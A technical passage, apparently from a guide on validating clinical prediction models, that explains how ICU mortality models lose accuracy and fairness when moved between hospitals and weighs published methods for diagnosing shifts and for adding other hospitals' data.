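"Worse" means the model was less able to distinguish patients who died from those who survived, as measured by the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the death rate, but death rates do not easily explain the differences. In the Boston test, for example, 8.5 percent of Medicaid patients and 8.3 percent of privately insured patients died.

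The result for Black patients has more support than the one for Medicaid patients because it appeared at both hospitals with the same model, though it is based on only about 30 deaths at each. The Medicaid gap disappeared in the test with the most deaths, so it may have been specific to Boston or due to chance. The striking result for Black patients after retraining adds little evidence because it probably rests on about four deaths. Both hospitals are wealthy teaching hospitals, so the comparison reveals less about other hospitals.

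The model's most obvious weakness, which affected every group, was that it missed deaths. At its threshold of 50 percent, it missed about three quarters of them in Boston and more than four fifths at Stanford. Its accuracy was nevertheless higher at Stanford, at 90.7 percent compared with 89.6 percent in Boston, because a smaller share of Stanford's patients died.

Different groups were worst served when performance was measured by calibration. At Stanford, the Boston model predicted an average risk of death of 7.0 percent, but 10.2 percent of patients died. It underestimated risk most for patients with Medicare, and more for women than for men. After retraining, the model's average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate for Black patients than for any other ethnic group, although it was worse at telling which patients would die in this group than in any other.

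## Tracing a performance gap to its cause

When a performance gap is larger than chance would explain, the evaluator needs to find its cause before choosing a remedy, because each kind of shift needs a different remedy.

| Difference at the target hospital | Example | First remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, P(X) | Many more patients over 80 | Train on more such patients, or give those in the training data more weight |
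| Outcome rate, P(Y), with the same signs of illness | Sepsis is more common but looks the same | Adjust the predicted risks to the local rate |
| Measurement | Oximeters that read too high, or a variable extracted differently | Correct the sensor, the conversion or the program |
| Relation, P(Y \| X) | Staff start vasopressors earlier | Retrain with local outcomes, or replace the affected variables |

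According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a statistical description of a shift can fit several causes. For example, if patients with the same recorded measurements die more often at the target hospital, the cause may be different treatment, unrecorded illness or a different discharge policy. A few simple checks can narrow the possibilities.

### Reweighting the source patients

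Suppose a model predicts a 5 percent risk of death for every younger patient and 20 percent for every older one, and both figures are correct at the source hospital, where 80 percent of patients are younger. At the target hospital, only 40 percent of patients are younger, and 30 percent of older patients die. The model's Brier score (lower is better) rises from 0.070 at the source to 0.151 at the target.

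To find out how much of this rise comes from the patients' ages, the evaluator gives each younger source patient a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each older one a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so that the source patients match the target's mix of ages. Their Brier score is now 0.115, so age explains 0.045 of the rise and 0.036 remains. If the reweighted score had reached 0.151, age alone could have explained the whole rise.

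With many variables, the evaluator can train a second model to tell source patients from target patients. If the two samples are the same size and this model gives a source patient a 75 percent probability of coming from the target, the patient's weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The method fails for target patients who have no counterpart at the source, such as newborns when the source has only adults.

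Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this problem by comparing the two places only on the kinds of patient that are common in both. They split a drop in performance into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- The model did worse on the shared patients than on other patients even at the source. Giving such patients more weight in training may help.
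- The model does worse on the shared patients at the target than at the source. The relation between measurements and outcome has changed, so the developer needs new local outcomes or additional variables.
- The model does worse on target patients who were rare or absent in training. The developer needs to collect data on more of them.

In the example, the three parts are 0.018, 0.022 and 0.041. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into how the method divides the loss between the first and third parts, because both reflect a change in patients.

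Pfohl and colleagues suggest that reweighting can also help explain a gap between patient groups in one hospital. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model, the false negative rates differed only because the groups had different mixes of risk, so weighting the patients to make those mixes match would remove the gap. If a gap remained after reweighting, that would suggest that the same measurements indicate different risks in the two groups, or that the model handles the groups differently.

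### Comparing calibration at equal risk

The evaluator can also compare death rates at the two hospitals among patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent die at the source and 30 percent at the target. A larger number of older patients at the target can't explain that difference.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when this check works. A model that predicts death reasons from a patient's present condition to a later outcome. A different case mix changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC may rise or fall. A model that recognises an existing illness reasons in the other direction, from effects to their cause. There, a different case mix means that the illness is more or less common, so the AUROC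 stays the same and the calibration changes. A fall in AUROC is therefore less worrying than a loss of calibration in a mortality model, and the reverse is true of a model that diagnoses pneumonia.

If neither measure changes, the two hospitals may have similar patients, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would do elsewhere. The rule does not hold if the model was already miscalibrated for some patients at the source, because average calibration will then change wherever those patients are more or less common. van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models and found that the AUROC varied more for models of prognosis, as the theory predicted, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnosis.

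To interpret a change in AUROC, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, use two benchmarks. For the first, they simulate an outcome for each target patient from the model's own predicted risk, which gives the AUROC to expect if every prediction were correct. For the second, they refit the model's coefficients on the target patients. They developed a model of death after brain injury in one trial, where its AUROC was 0.71, and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. Two of the results look almost the same:

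| Study | Actual AUROC | Expected if predictions were correct | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The patients in SLIN resembled each other more than those in the original trial, so they were harder to rank by risk, and refitting the model did not help. The patients in SAP were more varied and should have been easier to rank, but the model's coefficients were wrong for them. Coefficients can be wrong for new patients even when the AUROC is unchanged. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the AUROC was 0.92 in both settings, although it should have risen to 0.96 in the second.

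### Removing features and narrowing the comparison

If the inventory of hospital practices gives the developer reason to doubt certain features, the developer can retrain the model without them. If the retrained model does slightly worse at the source hospital but better at the target, the original model probably relied on a pattern specific to the source. If performance falls at both hospitals, the features were useful at both. If it changes at neither, the original model may not have used the features, or other features may contain the same information.

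Pike's comparison of the R2 and R3 models was a test of this kind, for features describing when and how often staff took measurements. Pike also repeated the training on 30 resamples of the Boston patients. The model with these features did better in eICU than the model without them in 11 of the 30, so an evaluator who trained each model only once could have reached either conclusion about whether the features help. By contrast, the features that describe the course of a patient's illness improved predictions in eICU in all 30.

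Finally, the evaluator can repeat the comparison within each ward and for each type of measuring device. If a gap between two groups disappears within every ward, the groups are probably concentrated in different wards. If it appears only where staff use a particular monitor, the evaluator should check that monitor against a more accurate instrument. A gap of similar size in every ward suggests a cause in the patients or in a hospital-wide practice.

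### Dividing a drop among several shifts

Reweighting for age attributed 0.045 of the rise in the example to age and the remaining 0.036 to the changed risk of older patients. If an evaluator starts with the changed risk instead, using the source's ages and the target's risks, the Brier score is 0.082, so the changed risk accounts for only 0.012 of the rise and age for the other 0.069. The order matters because errors in predicting older patients' risk raise the overall score more when there are more older patients.

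Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over the orders. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the shifts:

share of a shift = average over all orders of (error after adding the shift − error before adding it).

| Order | Share of age | Share of changed risk |
|---|---|---|
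| Age first | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Changed risk first | 0.069 | 0.012 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.057 | 0.024 |

The shares always add up to the total change, which is 0.081 here. A shift that doesn't affect the model's error has a share of zero, and one that improves performance has a negative share.

Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, to decide which shifts to consider. If age affects vital signs, and both affect the risk of death, three things could shift: the distribution of age, the distribution of vital signs at a given age, and the risk of death at a given age with given vital signs. Without the graph, an evaluator might attribute the performance gap to separate shifts in age and blood pressure when the change in blood pressure is only a result of the change in age.

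No hospital has the target's ages and the source's risks, so the error for each combination has to be estimated by reweighting source patients. The weight for a combination is the product of the weights for the shifts in it. Three shifts can be ordered in 6 ways and six shifts in 720, so the calculation uses approximations when the list is long.

A factor can account for a large share of the loss even when little of that loss is recoverable. Age accounts for 70 percent of the rise in Brier score in the example, mainly because deaths among older patients are harder to predict. Even a model with exactly the right risks for the target would have a Brier score of 0.145, so correcting the predictions could recover only 0.006 of the 0.081 rise.

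### An age shift built into eICU

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. They trained the model on data from the four largest eICU hospitals in the Midwest and applied it to the four largest in the South. They used only 250 patients from the South, to imitate a hospital with little data. Earlier work had found little loss of performance in this setting, so they removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known age shift. For the causal graph, they drew on the earlier analysis of eICU hospitals by Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara.

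The Brier score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 percent, to age. The researchers then added older patients to the Midwestern training data. The retrained model performed 10.8 percent better in the South, and the drop between regions shrank by 36.6 percent. It also did better than models trained only on the 250 Southern patients or on the two original datasets together. The method attributed another important part of the drop to the way vital signs depend on age and other demographics, so that would have been the next target.

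The experiment shows that the method can find a shift that researchers introduced deliberately, and that acting on the result can help. The correction was unusually easy because the missing patients came from the same region as the rest. A real hospital may have no older patients to add. At eICU's overall death rate, the 250 Southern patients would include only about 22 deaths, so shares estimated from a sample of this size would probably be imprecise.

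### When fairness carries over

A change in the performance gap between patient groups needs its own explanation, separate from that of a drop in average performance. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which three properties of a model stay the same at a new site. In the table, V stands for the model's inputs, Y for the outcome, A for the patient group and S for the site. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical line means "among patients with the same".

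| Property that carries over | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate among patients with the same inputs | Y ⊥ S \| V |
| Difference between groups in average predicted risk | V ⊥ S \| A |
| Differences between groups in false negative and false positive rates | V ⊥ S \| Y, A |

For a mortality model, the last condition requires that, within each group, the patients who die have the same distribution of measurements at both sites, and so do the survivors. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of deaths from sepsis and 40 percent of deaths from heart disease, in every group and at every site. At a general ICU, sepsis causes 80 percent of deaths among both younger and older patients, and heart disease causes the rest, so the false negative rate is 16 percent in each group. At another ICU, the mix is the same for younger patients, but sepsis causes only 30 percent of deaths among older patients. The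 false negative rate for older patients is therefore 31 percent, 15 percentage points higher than for younger patients, even though the model misses the same share of deaths from each illness as at the first ICU.

To learn which conditions fail, Schrouff and colleagues test whether the site directly affects each variable in a causal graph. For laboratory results, for example, they weight the patients so that age, sex, long-term illnesses and treatments match between the sites, then test whether the average results still differ. If they do, the site affects laboratory results in some way that the matched variables don't explain.

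#### General and cardiac ICUs in Boston

They applied these tests to MIMIC-III, with 17,641 patients from general ICUs as the source and 10,442 from two cardiac units as the target. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days.

The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both the general ICUs and the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of this gap would miss a change in which groups it affected, since accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was relatively low in the general ICUs but relatively high in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point in the general ICUs to 2.7 points in the cardiac units.

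The cardiac patients were older, and 65 percent were men, compared with 50 percent in the general ICUs. After weighting, the units still differed in five long-term illnesses and in treatments. The tests found no further direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs, or length of stay. There may still be one, because Schrouff and colleagues' method can reveal problems but, as they caution, can't establish that a relation is the same at both sites.

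Adjusting the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general ICUs reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. All of these patients were in the same hospital, so a correction that works well in one unit may need to be tested separately in another.

### Why single-cause corrections often fail

A compound shift changes several parts of the data at once. In the Boston units, the likely source was the reason for admission, which was not one of the model's inputs. A patient recovering from heart surgery differs from one with pneumonia in age, long-term illnesses, treatment and expected length of stay. A new device can have a similar effect, because it changes the measurements and may also be used on some kinds of patient before others. Hospitals differ in many such ways, so an evaluator should expect compound shifts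 unless there is evidence of a single cause.

Two shifts can also offset each other. If faulty oximeters cause a model to underestimate one group's risk by 4 percentage points, and more frequent testing of that group causes it to overestimate the risk by the same amount, the model will look perfectly calibrated for the group. Removing the testing features without correcting the oximeter error would then make the model underestimate the group's risk. Correcting for only one shift can bias estimates of performance too. In Ulichney and Coston's method, correcting only for the mix of patients or only for selective testing left the estimated error too low. The evaluator should therefore test corrections separately and together, using outcomes from the target hospital.

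### Newer attribution methods

Two studies from 2025 extend this work. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They used data from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven experts. When the model moved from one expert's outlines to another's, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4 percent to the experts and 1.6 percent to the images. When it moved to a new centre, the images accounted for an average of 6.5 percent and the experts for 2.6 percent. The spreads were larger than these averages (± 8.9 for the 7.4 percent and ± 9.1 for the 6.5 percent), so the averages are a poor guide to any single move.

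The other study suits a hospital's needs better. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for patient subgroups in which a model loses much more performance than average. Their method, SHIFT, doesn't need a detailed causal graph. It builds on *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which divided the average performance loss in a similar way. The user first sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has a loss above that threshold because of a change in P(X) or in P(Y | X). If so, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could account for the loss.

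They tried it on a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, which was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, where many patients have little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percent overall, but by 15.4 percent in a subgroup that made up 41.8 percent of the new hospital's patients. The most likely source of both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers checked the programs that prepared the data and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer showed a significant loss from a change in P(X). Retraining might have hidden the error without removing it. It makes sense to look for such mistakes before considering remedies that take more work.

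SHIFT needs a lot of data, though less than some alternatives. In simulations with 8,000 people from each site, it detected a harmful change in P(X) 94 percent of the time but a harmful change in P(Y | X) only 56 percent of the time. The average eICU hospital has fewer than 1,000 stays. The second stage also treats a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample may leave many possible explanations.

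### Assumed graphs, missing causes and race

Methods that use a causal graph need the graph to be correct, and data alone generally can't determine the direction of its arrows. Zhang and colleagues simulated a case in which only P(Y | X) had changed. The method attributed the entire performance change to that shift when given the correct graph, but split it between shifts in P(Y) and P(X | Y) when the arrow was reversed. An evaluator can repeat the analysis with each graph that clinicians consider plausible, and first address the causes that receive a large share in all of them.

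An evaluator also can't use a graph to attribute a performance gap to something that nobody recorded. The effect of unrecorded frailty, for example, will look like a change in P(Y | X). Admission decisions create a related problem. Pfohl and colleagues show that when some of the intended patients are missing from the data, both comparisons between groups and tests of independence can mislead unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about who is missing. In intensive care, the evaluator therefore needs to find out which patients doctors turned away and why.

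Race needs care because an arrow from race to blood pressure or death can look like a biological effect. Pfohl and colleagues link group membership to measurements and outcomes through unrecorded conditions that differ between groups, such as exposure to social disadvantage, rather than treating it as a direct cause of either. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a study of ICU deaths that compared Indigenous with other patients in Australia and African American with white patients in the US. The differences in mortality were in opposite directions in the two countries, but a causal analysis found similar mechanisms behind them.

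If a method attributes part of a gap to race, the evaluator should therefore look for the conditions behind it. Late arrival at hospital, less frequent monitoring and oximeters that read too high on dark skin could each lead to the same attribution, but a better sensor would help only with the last.

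## Adding other hospitals' patients to the training data

When a model does badly for patients who were rare in its training data, researchers usually suggest training it on more patients like them. *AI-driven healthcare*, a survey of fairness research, calls diverse and representative data a fundamental remedy for bias, and *Representation Matters* (2021) makes a similar argument about machine learning in general. But a scoping review, *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, found that most of the papers it covered recommended such remedies without testing them. A hospital that has used all its own records can get more only from other hospitals, where patients, equipment and clinical practice differ.

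### A larger sample and a new shift

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes how adding another hospital's patients makes the model's estimates steadier but also brings a distribution shift into the training data.

Suppose 20 percent of patients with a certain set of measurements die at the target hospital. If the hospital has records of 50 such patients, an estimate of their risk will typically be off by 5.7 percentage points through chance alone. The developer then adds 150 patients with the same measurements from another hospital.

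| Local patients | Risk at the other hospital | Typical error, local patients only | Typical error with 150 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 32% | 5.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 24% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

In the first row, the pooled estimate averages 23 percent, which is 3 points too high, but the chance error falls to about 3 points. The typical error is therefore √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and adding the other hospitals' patients helps. In the second row, the pooled estimate averages 29 percent, and adding them makes the estimate less accurate. With 500 local patients, the chance error is already so small that adding more patients can't reduce it much.

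Adding a hospital can also give the model a shortcut, which is to predict disease from the hospital a patient attended. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital or two and tested them on new images from both. They measured accuracy separately for images with and without the disease at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in the worst-served of these four groups. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for the images that a guess based on the hospital alone would have classified correctly and fell for the others. The networks had probably learned which hospital had more disease.

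Compton and colleagues then removed images from one hospital until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases, but the network then did better than one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Hospitals' death rates differ too, so an ICU mortality model could learn a similar shortcut, though probably less easily than an X-ray model.

### Choosing hospitals by similarity

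Shen and colleagues tested the trade-off on the 12 eICU hospitals with the most patients, using 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

To predict which additions would help, they trained a second model to tell two hospitals' patients apart. Their similarity score is the average probability this model gives that one hospital's patients came from that hospital. It is about 0.5 if the patients are indistinguishable and close to 1 if they are very different, so a low score means high similarity. The score had a statistically significant correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model moved from one hospital to another, but this accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates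 had no significant correlation with the change. Samples of 100 patients gave almost the same scores as samples of 2,000, so a hospital could calculate the score from a small sample before negotiating for the full data.

At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effects on racial groups were much less predictable. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58 to 83 percent at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75 to 50 percent at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop at hospital 199. Only 42 of its 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and two more wrong predictions could account for the drop.

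Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, calculated a similar score on encrypted records, so that hospitals could compare their patients without revealing them. Adding data from the most similar hospital improved the AUROC at 10 of the 12 hospitals, and adding data from the two or three most similar improved it at all 12. With three hospitals added, the median gain was 0.020, compared with 0.008 when they chose hospitals with a similar racial make-up. They did not report results by patient group, so an overall gain could have hidden a loss for a minority group.

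Evidence from outside intensive care is also mixed. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) reports that adding other sites' data improved predictions at six of ten research centres. The paper attributes the difference to how closely the best-matching site resembled the target. But one centre with a very close match gained little, and another with a much weaker match was among the six that improved.

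### Adding 1,000 patients to help one group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied whether a hospital could choose additions that would help a particular racial group. They used the same 12 eICU hospitals and three types of model: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM, a neural network for data recorded over time. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 local patients and tested it on 400 others. They then made three kinds of addition:

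- 1,000 patients from one other hospital.
- 1,000 more patients from the same hospital, as a control.
- Only the patients of one racial group from another hospital, up to 1,000.

A hospital's overall results didn't reliably reflect the results for each racial group. With logistic regression, adding patients from any hospital to hospital 458's training data improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients of "other" race. At hospital 420, accuracy sometimes fell for Black patients and those of other race even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. Differences between hospitals can't explain those losses, but chance could.

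Adding other hospitals' data always improved the overall AUROC at hospital 167 but always reduced it for Black patients. The reduction is weak evidence of harm, because a test set of 400 from that hospital would include only about 29 Black patients, of whom about two would die at a death rate of 7 percent.

#### Three selection rules

Tan and colleagues tested three ways to choose a hospital for a target group:

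- **Share:** choose the hospital where the group makes up the largest proportion of patients.
- **Number:** choose the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- **Similarity:** choose the hospital whose patients in the group most resemble the group's patients at the target, using the score from the earlier study.

The first two rules are forms of group balancing, which aims to increase a rare group's share of the training data. With logistic regression and boosted trees, none of the three rules predicted improvement for any group. With the LSTM, all three predicted improvement, but only for Black patients. Hospitals with a high share of Black patients tend to have many of them, so the rules overlap and these three results are not independent evidence. Tan and colleagues concluded that the rules were unreliable.

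One weakness of the number rule is that it counts patients rather than deaths. Hospital 73 has 622 Black patients, more than eight of the other 11 hospitals have, but its death rate is only 1.9 percent. If its Black patients died at that rate, about 12 of them died. At a death rate of 7 percent, about 36 of the 517 Black patients at hospital 188 would have died. A model learning to recognise Black patients at risk of dying could therefore learn more from the smaller group.

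The model also may not need patients from the group. If the same measurements indicate the same risk in every group, a white patient's record is as useful for training as a Black patient's. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the total constant. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final training included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source.

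Alloula and colleagues propose that balance between groups matters more when a model's internal features separate the groups clearly. In their experiments, neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's poor initial performance on that group reliably predicted whether adding more of its data would help. The experiments used images and text, so this explanation still needs testing on ICU records.

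#### Admission types in MIMIC-IV

As a second test, Tan and colleagues treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for white patients but lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients and 1.8 points for Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The urgent category contained only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients in total, so this is very weak evidence of harm to either group.

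The correlations for the selection rules also appear to contain a labelling error, because the accuracy changes listed for each group match a different group's in the main results. Pairing the change in Black patients' share with the accuracy changes in the main results gives a correlation of −0.25 across nine combinations, which still does not support choosing by share.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues then looked at how often the model flagged patients in each group. They define the mean discrepancy as the absolute difference between the share of patients the model flags and the share who die. In a group of N patients, the model flags TP + FP (correct flags plus false alarms), and TP + FN die (correct flags plus missed deaths), so

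mean discrepancy = |(TP + FP) − (TP + FN)| / N = |FP − FN| / N.

The share of wrong predictions is (FP + FN) / N, which is 1 minus the accuracy. The difference between two counts can't exceed their sum, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

Suppose 20 of 200 patients die and the model flags 44, of whom 12 die. That gives 32 false positives and 8 false negatives. The mean discrepancy is (44 − 20)/200, or 12 percent, so accuracy can't exceed 88 percent. The model makes 40 errors, so its accuracy is 80 percent.

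This bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, including one that flags patients at random, so finding that the eICU results satisfy it provides no evidence about hospitals or patients. A low discrepancy also doesn't guarantee a useful model. If the model flagged 20 survivors and none of the 20 patients who die, the discrepancy would be zero and accuracy would still be 80 percent.

Tan and colleagues also found that when adding another hospital's data reduced the discrepancy for a group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly a result of how the measures are defined. If a model flags almost nobody, it produces almost no false positives and the discrepancy nearly equals the error rate, so the two rise and fall together. The paper is inconsistent about whether the relation held for all groups or only for minority groups.

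They propose adding the hospital that reduces the target group's discrepancy most:

choose the hospital i with the lowest value of (discrepancy after adding i − discrepancy before).

To use this rule, a developer needs each candidate hospital's data and the outcomes of the group's patients at the target hospital. A developer who has both can compare missed deaths directly. The rule also uses the test patients to make the choice, so they can't provide a fair test of the chosen model.

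### Additions with and without recalibration

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of the predicted risks. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst addition at each hospital.

| Group | Addition | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 ± 1.6 | +3.4 ± 0.9 |
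| Black | Median | +0.6 ± 2.6 | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −5.9 ± 4.3 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 ± 2.2 | +8.7 ± 1.3 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 ± 3.2 | +0.1 ± 1.7 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 ± 2.8 | −13.0 ± 4.4 |
| White | Best | +2.3 ± 0.3 | +2.8 ± 0.1 |
| White | Median | +0.7 ± 0.9 | +2.2 ± 0.1 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 ± 2.7 | +1.2 ± 0.4 |

For white patients, combining data addition with recalibration generally gave the best results, including better worst cases. The paper's summary presents this as the general result, but for Black patients, recalibration increased the worst-case loss from 4.1 to 5.9 points and reduced the best-case gain. For patients of other race, it increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points.

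The choice of patients for recalibration may be part of the reason. Tan and colleagues used 200 patients drawn from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, not from the target hospital alone. If 4 percent of patients die at the target hospital and 10 percent at the added one, an equal mixture has a death rate of 7 percent. Recalibrating to that rate could make the predictions for the target's patients too high. A sample of 200 patients with that death rate would also include only about 14 deaths, most of them probably among white patients.

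The best and worst cases also exaggerate how much the choice of hospital matters. At a typical hospital among the 12, patients of other race would make up about 14 of 400 test patients, so one wrong prediction changes the group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Chance therefore partly determines which additions rank best and worst. Tan and colleagues concluded that choosing good data mattered more than recalibrating, but their comparison can't establish this because it set the best addition without recalibration against the worst addition with recalibration.

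### What accuracy leaves out

High accuracy can hide missed deaths, as in Al Noman and colleagues' experiments. If 6 percent of patients die, a model that predicts no deaths is 94 percent accurate.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients die, and a model flags 45 of them along with 135 survivors. It makes 150 errors, so its accuracy is 85 percent, and it misses 25 percent of deaths. The developer then adds training data from a hospital where very few patients die. The new model predicts lower risks and flags nobody, so it misses every death. Yet its accuracy rises to 94 percent and its mean discrepancy falls from 12 percent to 6 percent, so adding the hospital would improve both of Tan and colleagues' main measures.

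According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a model that predicts every risk correctly may not have the highest accuracy unless the classification threshold is 50 percent or equal to the outcome rate. For example, at a threshold of 10 percent, a model that correctly gives a group of patients a 15 percent risk flags them all and misclassifies the 85 percent who do not have the outcome. A model that wrongly gives them a 9 percent risk flags none and misclassifies only the 15 percent who do.

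Several of Tan and colleagues' conclusions therefore need rechecking with false negative rates and calibration in each group: the gains from the best additions, the value of mean discrepancy as a guide, the comparison between choosing data and recalibrating, and the harm from recalibration. Recalibration may have lowered accuracy by flagging more patients, and so missed fewer deaths. The finding that share, number and similarity are unreliable guides has more support, because with logistic regression none of them predicted a change in a group's AUROC either. However, small numbers of deaths could have hidden a real relationship.

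### Deciding whether to add a hospital

None of these studies provides a rule that can replace a test at the target hospital. The evaluator and developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Check that a shortage of data is the problem.** More patients won't correct a faulty oximeter or a variable that the program extracts wrongly. If the local model's performance is still rising as its training sample grows, additional patients are more likely to help.

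2. **Count the local patients.** Londschien and colleagues estimated how many local patients it would take to match a model trained on outside data. For most of their ICU databases, the answer was between 1,500 and 15,000, and outside data stopped helping once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For predicting two blood test results at a Chinese children's hospital, outside data were worth only about 100 local patients. These figures are for organ failure and blood tests, so they are only a rough guide for mortality models.

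3. **Screen the candidates.** The evaluator compares outcome definitions, available variables, death rates and the number of deaths in each patient group, and calculates a similarity score from about 100 patients per hospital. A poor score is a reason for caution, but a good one doesn't show that the addition will help a particular group.

4. **Train the alternatives.** The developer trains one model on local patients only and another with each promising hospital added. If there are enough local patients, a control model with the same number of extra local patients shows how much a larger sample helps without a new shift.

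5. **Choose and test on different patients.** The evaluator uses one set of target patients to choose among the models and another to test the chosen one. For each group, the evaluator compares false negative rates, false positive rates and calibration at the threshold set in advance.

6. **Count the deaths on which the models disagree.** Suppose a group has 50 deaths in the final test. The enlarged model flags 7 that the local model missed, and misses 2 that the local model flagged. The false negative rate falls by 10 percentage points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 18 percent of the time, so the evaluator would need more deaths to be confident of the gain.

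7. **Apply limits set beforehand.** For example, the hospital might require a lower false negative rate in the target group and reject any addition that raises another group's rate by more than 3 points. If the test has too few deaths to check those limits, the hospital should keep the local model, provided it performs acceptably, while it collects more outcomes.

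## Training models to carry over to new hospitals

A hospital with few records, or no staff to prepare them, needs a model that works without local training. Three Dutch hospitals use an ICU readmission tool trained on each hospital's own data, but *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* points out that local training takes time and money and is hard for hospitals with little data. Developers therefore try to train a single model that also works at hospitals whose data it was not trained on. The simplest way is to pool records from several hospitals and train as usual. More complex methods change the training itself so that the model depends less on relationships that hold at only some of the hospitals.

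### Ordinary pooled training

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, such as the log loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. If hospital h supplies n_h of the n training patients and the model's average loss there is L_h, ordinary pooled training minimises

Σ (n_h / n) × L_h.

Empirical risk minimisation trains a model to minimise the average loss over all patients, so a large hospital influences the model more than a small one. Some developers give each hospital equal weight instead.

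Pooling data from several hospitals weakens the influence of a habit peculiar to one of them. In the earlier lactate example, 25 percent of tested patients and 5 percent of untested patients died at hospital A, while 11 percent of both groups died at hospital B. Across the two hospitals combined, 108 of the 600 tested patients died (18 percent), compared with 112 of the 1,400 untested patients (8 percent). A model trained on the combined data gives the test less weight as a warning sign than a model trained at A alone does. It still overestimates the risk of tested patients at B, and a flexible model that can tell the hospitals apart may learn A's habit in full.

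### Pooling four databases

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, tested training on pooled data, using 334,812 intensive care stays from four databases: eICU, MIMIC-IV, Bern and Amsterdam. Neural networks tested on patients from the same database they were trained on had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for acute kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. On other databases, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.200. Networks trained on several databases did roughly as well as the best network trained on a single database.

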